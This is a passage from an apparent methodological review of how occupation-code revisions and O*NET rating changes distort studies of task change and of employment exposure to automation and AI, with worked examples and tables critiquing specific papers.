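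To guard against this kind of error, Ross averaged the ratings, weighted by employment, within broad occupations (five digits) and minor groups (three digits). This also reduces the effect of changes in the codes. For example, registered nurses and the three occupations split from them in 2010 are in the same minor group, though not in the same broad occupation. The estimate was zero at both levels.

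The 17 releases span four O*NET occupation lists. Ross was less careful with SOC occupations that had subdivisions, taking a simple average of the subdivisions. He describes such cases as very few, but they became more common with the 2009 list, and new subdivisions can shift a simple average even when nobody's work changes.

Two years later, *Routine-biased technical change* (Ross, 2017) reported an effect on wages. In a model that again controlled for both the person and the occupation, moving up ten percentiles in routine tasks was associated with wages 0.09% to 0.35% lower in 2004 and 0.42% to 2.43% lower in 2013. For abstract tasks, the figures were 0.42% to 2.27% in 2004 and 0.42% to 2.43% in 2013. The article's summary also calls these a "penalty", probably by mistake, since the numbers are positive and the article is about a premium for abstract tasks.

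The 2017 article's new result more likely comes from using ratings that job holders had updated than from using coarser codes, which the 2015 paper had already done. Dropping analysts' old ratings and copied ratings should reduce the error in measured changes, which would make a real effect easier to find.

The 2017 article also gives separate effects for different years, whereas the main 2015 estimates assumed a constant effect. If wages grew more slowly in occupations that were already routine in 2004, the estimated penalty for routine work would grow by 2013 even if no occupation's tasks had changed. The larger 2013 figures may therefore partly measure a falling price for routine work. The small 2004 penalty depends more on actual changes in tasks. The two papers differ in both the ratings and the model, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the 2015 estimate would have changed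 with better ratings alone.

*The Effect of Intensive Margin Changes to Task Content on Employment Dynamics* (Ross, 2021) finds that changes in tasks within occupations are strongly related to how often people leave work or switch occupations. This is consistent with the suggestion that technology moves people between jobs.

### Routine work since 1980

Consoli and colleagues needed a measure that exists in both the dictionary and O*NET. They settled on four pairs of items, for mathematics, language, manual dexterity and clerical work, and combined them into an index of routine work:

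routine intensity = log[(clerical + manual) / (mathematics + language)]

They then averaged the detailed occupations in each source into 322 groups, giving every detailed occupation the same weight. Between 1980 and 2010 the index fell by 0.166, which is equivalent to a fall of about 15% in the ratio. Change within occupations accounts for 0.062 of this, or 37%.

| | 1980–1990 | 1990–2000 | 2000–2010 | 1980–2010 |
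|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within occupations | 0.022 | −0.072 | −0.011 | −0.062 |
| Between occupations | −0.032 | −0.025 | −0.011 | −0.067 |
| Between industries | −0.018 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.037 |
| Total | −0.028 | −0.107 | −0.031 | −0.166 |
| Earlier source | Dictionary, 1977 | Dictionary, 1991 | O*NET 4.0 | – |
| Later source | Dictionary, 1991 | O*NET 4.0 | O*NET 18.0 | – |

The within part fell sharply only in the 1990s, which is also when the data switch from the dictionary to O*NET. In the other two decades combined it rose by 0.011. The claim that a third of the decline happened within occupations therefore depends on the one decade whose start and end come from different databases. (A footnote names release 5.0 instead of 4.0 as the starting point for the 2000s, but this would make little difference, since most ratings in the two releases are the same.)

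The items in the two databases don't match perfectly either. The dictionary's "Clerical Perception" is an aptitude for noticing detail in text and tables, as in proofreading. O*NET's "Clerical" is knowledge of office procedures, such as managing files. An inspector who checks labels might score high on the first and low on the second.

The equal weights could also cause trouble at the switch from the dictionary to O*NET, because each group's average goes from covering many narrow occupations to covering a few broad ones. Consoli and colleagues chose equal weights so that new kinds of jobs within a group would count as change in its tasks. But with equal weights, a change in how finely a database divides the same jobs also counts as change in the group's tasks.

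The results for professional and managerial occupations look especially suspicious. Their within part fell by 0.175 in the 1990s and then rose by 0.140 in the 2000s. Consoli and colleagues suggest that computers took over some complex work after 2000, but also mention a possible limitation of their measure. Unusual values in O*NET 4.0 would produce the same fall and recovery. The standard deviation of the index across all workers also rose from 0.438 in 1990 to 0.552 in 2000, then dropped to 0.363 in 2010.

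The researchers tested the link between the databases in several ways. Of their four measures, only clerical work had a significantly different average in 1990 and 2000. Their main results held when they replaced release 4.0 with release 11.0, in which job holders had rated occupations with 96.6% of employment. This is a helpful check on the analysts' ratings, but the results for the 1990s still come from comparing the dictionary with O*NET.

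The study's best evidence that some of the change is real comes from a separate household survey on computer use. Routine intensity fell more in the 1990s in occupations where computer use grew more. A bad match between two databases would not obviously produce that pattern. But the estimate is a little too strong, because it implies that computers reduced routine intensity by 1.6 times the actual fall.

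Consoli and colleagues also found that, among occupations that started with similar routine intensity, those that became less routine gained more employment over the 30 years. By decade, this link was statistically significant only in the 1990s, so it depends on the same switch between databases. The researchers warn that differences between the sources may bias their results. It seems safest to treat the 37% as a rough estimate and to put more trust in the finding that employment moved away from routine occupations, which appears in all three decades.

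### Which workers' tasks changed

Cole and colleagues used about 13.2 million responses to the American Community Survey from 2005 to 2019. For comparisons over time, they kept only people in occupations that appear in both years. They ranked groups of workers, defined by age, race or ethnicity, and gender, from 0 to 100 on five kinds of tasks. To estimate the effect of people moving between occupations, they held every occupation's ratings at their 2005 values. They attributed the remaining change to changes within occupations.

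Routine cognitive work, which includes repeating the same tasks and being exact, shows how different the results can be for different groups:

| Women | Rank in 2005 | Rank in 2019 | Change within occupations | Change between occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, aged 55 to 67 | 21 | 57 | 32 | 4 |
| Black, aged 55 to 67 | 56 | 85 | 13 | 16 |
| White, aged 16 to 24 | 52 | 62 | 49 | −39 |

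Cole and colleagues conclude that most of the change came from the occupations themselves. They add that either part can be the larger one, depending on the group, and the table supports this more cautious claim.

Ranks remove some errors and introduce others. If job holders give higher ratings than analysts in every occupation, the ranks don't change, which helps in a study that starts in 2005. But a group's rank can rise because other groups' work changed, and if every job became equally more routine, no rank would move. Ranks also exaggerate small differences when many groups have similar scores. This might explain why movement between occupations lowered the rank of young women by 33 to 39 places in all four racial and ethnic groups, even though employment generally shifts much more slowly than such a drop suggests.

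The study calculates the within-occupation part as a remainder, so that part also includes the interaction and any errors in the ratings. Like the study of nested skills by Hosseinioun and colleagues, this one starts in 2005, so unless the researchers removed the old dictionary-based ratings, part of the change within occupations comes from replacing them. Because the study keeps only occupations present in both years, it can't show whether, for instance, older workers were less likely to enter new occupations.

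### Job advertisements as a check

Job advertisements avoid several of these problems. Researchers can code ads from every year to a single occupation list, so a revision of the SOC does not break the series. Each ad also has its own date, whereas an O*NET rating may be ten years old.

Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017), in *The evolving U.S. occupational structure*, used the text of help-wanted ads from 1960 to 2000 to measure the tasks in each occupation. They found that changes within occupations explained at least as much of the decline in routine tasks as shifts in employment did. This supports the general finding of the O*NET studies with data collected independently of O*NET.

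Newspaper job ads give some support to the results of Consoli and colleagues for the 1990s, the most doubtful decade in their study. They note that the ads, too, show change within occupations speeding up compared with the 1980s. The ad data did not switch from one database to another in the 1990s, so the acceleration was probably real, even if its size in the O*NET data is uncertain. Consoli and colleagues think ads capture changes in professional work better, while their own measure is better for clerical and blue-collar jobs. They also worry that ads do not represent low-skilled workers well.

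Meisenbacher and colleagues have processed more than 155 million online job ads from 2015 to 2025. The ads come from the National Labor Exchange, a partnership between employers and state workforce agencies. One program compares the sentences in each ad with O*NET's task statements and keeps close matches. Another assigns an occupation code from the job title. Both programs use O*NET release 29.1 for all years, so no crosswalk is needed to compare data from before and after the 2019 revision. Because the task list is fixed, the first program can't detect new kinds of tasks that O*NET has not yet described.

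Coding ads by title is a weak point because one title can fit several occupations. O*NET links "data analyst" to nine. Meisenbacher and colleagues tested their program on employers' applications to hire foreign workers, which include a job title and an occupation code. The program chose the same code as the employer for 72% of applications at the two-digit level and 47% at the six-digit level. No program could match every employer's code from the title alone, because employers often give the same title different codes, and some may choose a code with a lower minimum wage. Still, if the mix of miscoded ads changes over time, an occupation will seem to change even if the jobs in it haven't, as it does when a study overlooks that the occupation was split.

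The task matches also contain errors. The researchers estimate that 85% of the matches they keep are correct and that the program finds 56% of the tasks in the ads. In one of their most striking results, "Assign duties or responsibilities to project personnel" rose from 0.6% of extracted tasks in 2015 to 6.0% in 2025, which they present as a sign of more project-based work.

The same task is the first match in the paper's example of how the program works, which uses an ad for a barista. That ad mentions coaching fellow baristas but no projects. The match may come from general terms in the ad, such as "responsibilities." If so, some of the tenfold increase could reflect a trend in how employers write ads. Checking a few hundred matches from each year by hand would help settle the question.

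Job ads and job holders also describe the same work differently. Firefighters say their most important task is to rescue survivors from burning buildings, accident sites and water hazards. In the ads, the most common task is "Participate in firefighting efforts," and interviewing and hiring applicants is also in the top 15. Employers can leave out what every applicant already knows, so a task's absence from an ad is weak evidence that the job does not involve it.

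Job ads measure hiring rather than employment. An occupation with high turnover will have many ads even if it is not growing, and one ad can stand for several vacancies or none. Online ads also over-represent large firms and highly educated workers. To decompose changes for the whole workforce, researchers would still need to weight the ads by employment, which requires matching federal employment data across SOC versions.

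Like O*NET's surveys, job ads have changed over time in how they are collected and worded. The National Labor Exchange improved its data collection in 2018 and again in 2021. The share of ads that mention pay was 10% to 13% before 2022 and reached 39.6% in May 2025, with large increases in states that passed pay transparency laws. Employers were already paying wages, so the increase reflects a change in what they advertised.

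Ads also became noticeably easier to read after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that recruiters may have begun to write them with language models. If so, some of the tasks that appear more often since then may reflect a model's phrasing more than the job itself. This would affect the years that matter most for studying AI's effects on work.

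## How code revisions affect studies of automation and AI exposure

Most studies of automation and AI give each occupation one exposure score, an estimate of how much of its work a technology could do, and compare employment or wages between occupations with high and low scores. Although these studies do not follow an occupation's tasks over time, code revisions still affect them because the scores and the employment figures often use different lists of occupations.

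### From a list of tasks to an employment figure

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the payroll company ADP to study employment in occupations exposed to AI. Their main scores come from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in which people and the language model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time that each O*NET task takes. Getting from those tasks to a payroll record takes six steps:

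| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the tasks | O*NET lists what people in each occupation do | Another release may list different tasks |
| 2. Score the tasks | GPT-4 judges each task | The judgments go out of date as AI improves |
| 3. Score the occupations | Eloundou and colleagues average the tasks in each eight-digit occupation | The average depends on how much each task counts |
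| 4. Shorten the codes | Brynjolfsson and colleagues cut the codes to six digits | Subdivisions with different scores now share a code |
| 5. Change SOC version | A federal crosswalk links the 2018 codes to 2010 codes | Splits and mergers need weights |
| 6. Attach the workers | ADP gives each of over 7,000 job titles a 2010 code | Some titles are missing or fit several codes |

If task *t* has score *e*ₜ and weight *s*ₜ, and the weights add up to 1, the occupation's score in step 3 is

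*E* = Σₜ *s*ₜ*e*ₜ

In the version that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, of which eight score 1 and six score 0.5, has an exposure of 11/20, or 0.55. If a later release drops three of the unexposed tasks, the score becomes 11/17, or 0.65, even though neither AI nor the work has changed. O*NET's stricter rule for task relevance, introduced in release 29.0, could have this effect.

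The paper also describes the payroll codes in step 6 as 2010 SOC codes, but they may be more detailed than that. Its list of the largest occupations includes "police patrol officers", which is an O*NET subdivision and not an SOC occupation. ADP therefore seems to use O*NET's own 2010 list, at least in part.

### Scoring an occupation that splits

Suppose an old occupation split into two new ones, with exposure scores of 0.8 and 0.2. A researcher whose employment data use the old code needs a single score. Equal weights give 0.50. If 90% of the workers are in the more exposed part, the right answer is

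0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If only 10% of them are, the exposure score is 0.26. Studies often rank occupations by exposure and divide them into fifths, so an error of 0.24 could easily put this occupation in the wrong fifth.

The opposite conversion causes a different error. If the score describes the old occupation and the employment data use the new codes, both parts get the same score, 0.74, which is close for the larger part but far too high for the smaller one.

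Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their conversion to six-digit 2010 codes but not the weights they used. A related dashboard, described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), merges some six-digit codes to match the exposure and payroll data, leaving more than 730 occupations.

### How errors in exposure change an estimated effect

If errors in an exposure score are random, meaning unrelated to true exposure and to everything else that affects the outcome, they only make the score's estimated effect too small. The true effect is multiplied by the same kind of factor as in Ross's study of wages, σ²(true exposure) / [σ²(true exposure) + σ²(error)]. With a standard deviation of 0.20 for true exposure and 0.10 for the error, the factor is 0.8, so a true effect of −10 percentage points would look like −8.

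Measured gaps between groups shrink in a similar way. Let *a* be the share of workers in the high-exposure group who belong in the low-exposure group, and *b* the share of workers in the low-exposure group who belong in the high-exposure group. If the misplaced workers are typical of the group they belong in, the measured gap is (1 − *a* − *b*) times the true gap. With 10% misplaced in each group, a true gap of −20 points is measured as −16 points.

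Errors in computer occupations are unlikely to be random. These occupations tend to have high exposure, their codes have changed a lot, and their employment rises and falls for reasons unrelated to exposure. An error that affects most of them in the same direction can make the estimated effect too large.

Suppose the occupation that split is a computer occupation with a true score of 0.74, and its employment fell by 5.4%. Every other occupation has a score of 0.20 and no change in employment. The true slope is −5.4 / 0.54, or −10 percentage points per unit of exposure. With the equally weighted score of 0.50, the slope becomes −5.4 / 0.30, or −18. If the error had raised the score, the slope would have been too shallow.

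A simple check is to leave out computer occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did so and still found that young workers' employment had fallen behind in exposed occupations, so errors in the codes for computer occupations can't fully explain their result.

### Scores that describe one moment

Exposure scores have drawn on several parts of O*NET. In a 2013 preprint, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne combined some O*NET ratings with their own judgments about which occupations machines could take over completely. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerization. Edward Felten and colleagues later surveyed people about how AI applications relate to O*NET's abilities, and Michael Webb compared patent text with O*NET's task descriptions. Eloundou and colleagues then scored the tasks for exposure to language models.

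The five sets of scores behind the AI exposure categories of the Bureau of Labor Statistics do not all describe the same year:

| Source of scores | What it uses from O*NET | Year of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Abilities | 2020 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | 2023 |
| Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues | Tasks | 2023 |
| Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude | Tasks | 2023 for tasks, 2025 for use of Claude |
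| Microsoft | Intermediate work activities | Mainly 2024 |

The data from 2023 and 2024 must follow O*NET's 2019 list, and the data from 2020 probably follow the 2010 list. The bureau converted all five sets to the 2018 SOC, but the conversion cannot give separate scores to two occupations that the original source scored together.

Applying a score to other years assumes that each occupation's tasks and the technology's capabilities stayed the same. For a study of 2021 to 2026, the assumption about technology is probably the weaker one. The bureau says its three theoretical sources cover only what AI could do by mid-2023.

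For longer periods, the assumption about tasks is a serious problem. In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, the economist Tianyu Fan studies how easily workers can escape automation by changing occupation. Fan used GPT-4o to assess about 19,200 current O*NET tasks in 862 occupations, once for industrial robots and other machines and once for AI. It classified about 6,000 of them, roughly a third, as tasks AI could perform. Fan then joined the automation scores to wage records and to long-run employment changes from the census and later surveys.

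A current list of tasks is a poor record of past automation. If machines took over most of an occupation's routine tasks in the 1990s, those tasks may no longer be on the list, and the occupation will seem less exposed than it was. The error is largest in occupations where the most tasks were automated, so it isn't random and could bias results in either direction.

Fan's main finding is that automation and AI tend to affect occupations with similar skills, which leaves workers with fewer good alternatives. Workers recover only about 20% of their wage losses by moving to other occupations. The finding about similar skills seems more secure than the 20% estimate, because it depends mostly on how occupations compare now, while the estimate also depends on how workers responded to past automation.

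Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, note that in leading models, the tasks in each occupation are fixed. In their model, workers can spend more time on the remaining tasks after AI takes one over. In exposed office jobs, the workers best at processing information lose wages, while those better at dealing with customers or coordinating work can gain. If work does change this way, a 2023 exposure score will gradually stop describing the occupation, even if its code never changes.

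### Frank and colleagues on changing skills

Few studies test whether exposure scores predict changes in an occupation's skills. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, did this with O*NET, and they tried to avoid a break in the codes. Their method appears in full in the supplement to the preprint, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023). They rescaled the importance of each skill to run from 0 to 1, counting abilities, knowledge and work activities as skills too. If *a*ₛ is the importance of skill *s* in 2010 and *b*ₛ its importance in a later year, then

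skill change = 1 − Σₛ min(*a*ₛ, *b*ₛ) / Σₛ max(*a*ₛ, *b*ₛ)

The result is 0 if nothing changed. If an occupation has two skills, and the importance of one stays at 0.5 while the other rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the change is 1 − 0.9/1.1, or 0.18. The main analysis includes each occupation only once, in a year when O*NET updated it, which gives 479 observations from 2011 to 2017.

The researchers ended their data at 2017 because the SOC changed in 2018, and merged or split codes could look like changes in skills. The precaution was sensible, but they applied it too early. O*NET kept its 2010 list of occupation codes until release 25.1, in November 2020, so they could have used data from 2018, 2019 and most of 2020.

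The start of the period is riskier. The supplement identifies the data by year without naming a release, so the baseline for 2010 could be any of these:

| Possible baseline | Occupation list | Source of most skill ratings | Problem when comparing with 2011 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 14.0, June 2009 | 2009 | Job holders | Both the codes and the source of the skill ratings change |
| Release 15.0, July 2010 | 2009 | Analysts | The codes change |
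| Release 15.1, February 2011 | 2010 | Analysts | Neither changes |

"2010" most naturally refers to release 15.0. If so, the study is affected by a code revision that O*NET had already adopted, but not by one it had yet to adopt. The errors may be limited because O*NET carried most ratings over unchanged, but joining on raw codes would still lose or mismatch some occupations.

Individually, the scores give conflicting results. Occupations that an earlier study had rated as more suitable for machine learning changed more, while those with higher scores from Felten and colleagues changed less. Together, the scores improved predictions of skill change by 61.1% in the published version, but this figure is not the share of the variation they explain. In the preprint, where the improvement was 58.8%, a regression on all the data explained 25% of the variation with controls for year and major occupation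 group, and 36% after adding the scores.

Noise in the ratings could produce some of this relationship. The measure treats every difference as a change, so random errors add up instead of canceling out. With the typical precision of job holders' importance ratings, an occupation with an average rescaled importance of 0.5 would show a skill change of about 0.16 even if its work had stayed the same. An occupation with an average of 0.3 would show a change of about 0.25, because the same errors are larger relative to the total.

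Occupations that need few skills would therefore seem to change more. Frank and colleagues found more change in occupations with fewer college graduates and in those that Frey and Osborne considered easier to automate, but real change could produce the same pattern. Repeating the analysis with releases 15.1 and 25.0 and comparing each occupation's change with the amount expected from noise would help to show how much of the pattern is real.

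### Studies of AI and employment since 2025

Brynjolfsson and colleagues track between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is about 19% lower (1 − 0.89/1.10) than if it had grown as it did in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The researchers present these as descriptive facts and do not claim that AI caused all of the gap.

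The payroll records use one list of occupations throughout. A poor crosswalk could put an occupation in the wrong fifth, but the occupation would stay there every month, so the error couldn't create a sudden break in the trend.

The study also provides some of the best evidence on how much the conversion of codes can matter. Since the first version, in August 2025, the researchers have improved their crosswalk, filled in missing occupation codes and added later data. With the original rules for which firms to include, their estimates for young workers within the same firms changed as follows:

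| Exposure group | August 2025 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | −11.7 | −5.3 (not statistically significant) |
| Second most exposed fifth | −10.5 | −12.8 |

(The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages for changes of this size.)

The estimate for the most exposed fifth fell by more than half, possibly because the new crosswalk moved some declining occupations into the next group. But all three changes happened together, so the table does not show how much the crosswalk contributed.

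The 19% figure should be less sensitive because it combines the two most exposed fifths, so an occupation that moves between them does not affect it. The figure changes only when occupations cross the boundary with the middle fifth, though a single large occupation there could still have a noticeable effect.

Missing codes are another source of uncertainty. Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample, so the researchers filled in codes from the same worker's other records where they could. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 8% without this step, by 7% when they used only earlier records, and by 12% when they used both earlier and later ones. Their conclusion that the choice does not drive their findings is fair for the direction of the change, but the 12% decline in their preferred version is 50% larger than the decline without filling in codes.

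They also tried five other exposure measures, including one based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. With each measure, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13%. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on the judgments of Eloundou and colleagues. It is weaker evidence about the crosswalk, because they converted all the measures to ADP's codes in the same way.

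Other studies look for effects on total employment. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the Budget Lab at Yale used the federal household survey and found little relationship between exposure and changes in total employment. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, used five exposure measures from four papers and also found no sign of large overall job losses. In the payroll data, employment at all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth and by about 6% across the whole sample.

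Random errors in exposure could make a real effect look smaller in these studies, but only very large errors would hide a big effect.

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) link O*NET to the household survey and focus on occupations that involve a lot of programming, rather than ranking every occupation. Employment in these occupations has continued to grow, but much more slowly since the release of ChatGPT. Treating coders as one group makes the result less sensitive to workers moving between computer occupation codes, as long as both codes are in the group.

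### Exposure from AI use and job advertisements

Records of how people use AI can replace some of the guesswork about its capabilities. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. A task counts toward an occupation's exposure if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it at work. Use that automates a task gets full weight, and use in which a person works with Claude gets half. Anthropic then averages the tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on them, to score about 800 occupations.

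The measure updates the information about AI but not about jobs. Claude's users may be doing tasks that O*NET has not yet listed, and these count only if they resemble a listed task. The scores are also organized by O*NET code, so joining them to employment data requires the usual conversions.

*Artificial Intelligence & Labor* (2026) compares Claude usage with seven other exposure measures for 586 matched occupations. These occupations account for 91% of Claude use in Anthropic's data, but they could account for a much smaller share of workers, since many people work in occupations where hardly anyone uses Claude.

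Job advertisements can also provide new information about jobs. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, collected 752.6 million Chinese job ads from 2022 to 2026 and built their own list of 44,479 tasks from what employers wrote. They scored each task for exposure to language models and applied the same list to every month, so revisions to codes or tasks cannot create a trend in the scores. Their scores correlate at 0.73 to 0.79 with leading published measures.

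The ads also show that a single score per occupation can hide large differences between jobs. For "production worker," average exposure is about 0.17 in the lowest-paid jobs and 0.48 in the highest-paid ones, which involve more documentation and coordination. If a revision gave the better-paid jobs their own code, its score would be much higher than the old occupation's, even if nobody's work had changed. Java developers, by contrast, have nearly the same tasks at every level of experience.

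Within occupations that employers kept advertising, the mix of tasks stayed roughly the same on average. The share of exposed tasks fell mainly because the occupations that contain them made up a smaller share of ads. This gives some support to using fixed scores over a period as short as four years, at least in China, but not over decades, when studies of US work find large changes within occupations.

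Comparing O*NET releases is not a reliable way to test the assumption that an occupation's tasks stay fixed. Chen, Fang and colleagues point out that the task list for computer programmers changed little between the 2015 and 2026 releases, although programmers' work changed a great deal. Scores based on the two lists would be almost the same, which would make the assumption look much safer than it is.

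### Long panels and broad groups

Trends that span 2018 to 2021 are especially sensitive to code changes, because the main federal surveys and O*NET adopted the 2018 SOC at different times during those years. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, tracks wages and employment in 321 matched occupations from 2015 to 2025. These are well under half of the detailed occupations in the 2018 SOC, though they may include a larger share of workers.

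In a panel that runs from 2015 to 2025, a change in what an occupation code covers can look like an effect of AI. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers from 2015 to 2020, and a wider definition raises the count to 120,000 from 2021 on. Average employment is then 105,000 for 2015 to 2022 and 120,000 for 2023 to 2025. A study that compares those two periods would find 14% growth after ChatGPT's release, although the increase came from the new definition and happened in 2021. Controlling for each occupation's usual level of employment would not remove this error. Starting the panel in 2021 or later, or plotting each year separately, would help.

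Two sources can also disagree when neither has changed its codes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll data with the American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024, after the survey had switched to the 2018 SOC. They measured how much faster young workers' employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed:

| Sector | Payroll data | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
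| All | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

A code revision can't explain these gaps, because neither source changed its code list during those years. Possible causes include the larger-than-average firms in the payroll data, the Census Bureau's 2024 revision of the survey's population weights, and differences in how the two sources assign codes. The sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where many exposed jobs are, so coding errors are less likely to explain the decline there.

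Results for broad groups depend much less on the codes. Frank and colleagues' unemployment analysis uses only SOC major groups, and few occupations changed major group in 2010. Using monthly unemployment benefit records from 2010 to 2020, they found that no single exposure score explained more than 10.7% of the differences in unemployment risk. Adding all the scores to a model with controls for skills, education, state and time raised the share explained from 57.4% to 75.5%.

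An exposure score may not be valid for every year, even when the occupation codes are stable. Frank and colleagues used every score for the whole decade, including the one for language models that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. In their data, occupations more exposed to language models had a slightly lower risk of unemployment, other things being equal. ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022, so the score must reflect some other difference between occupations.
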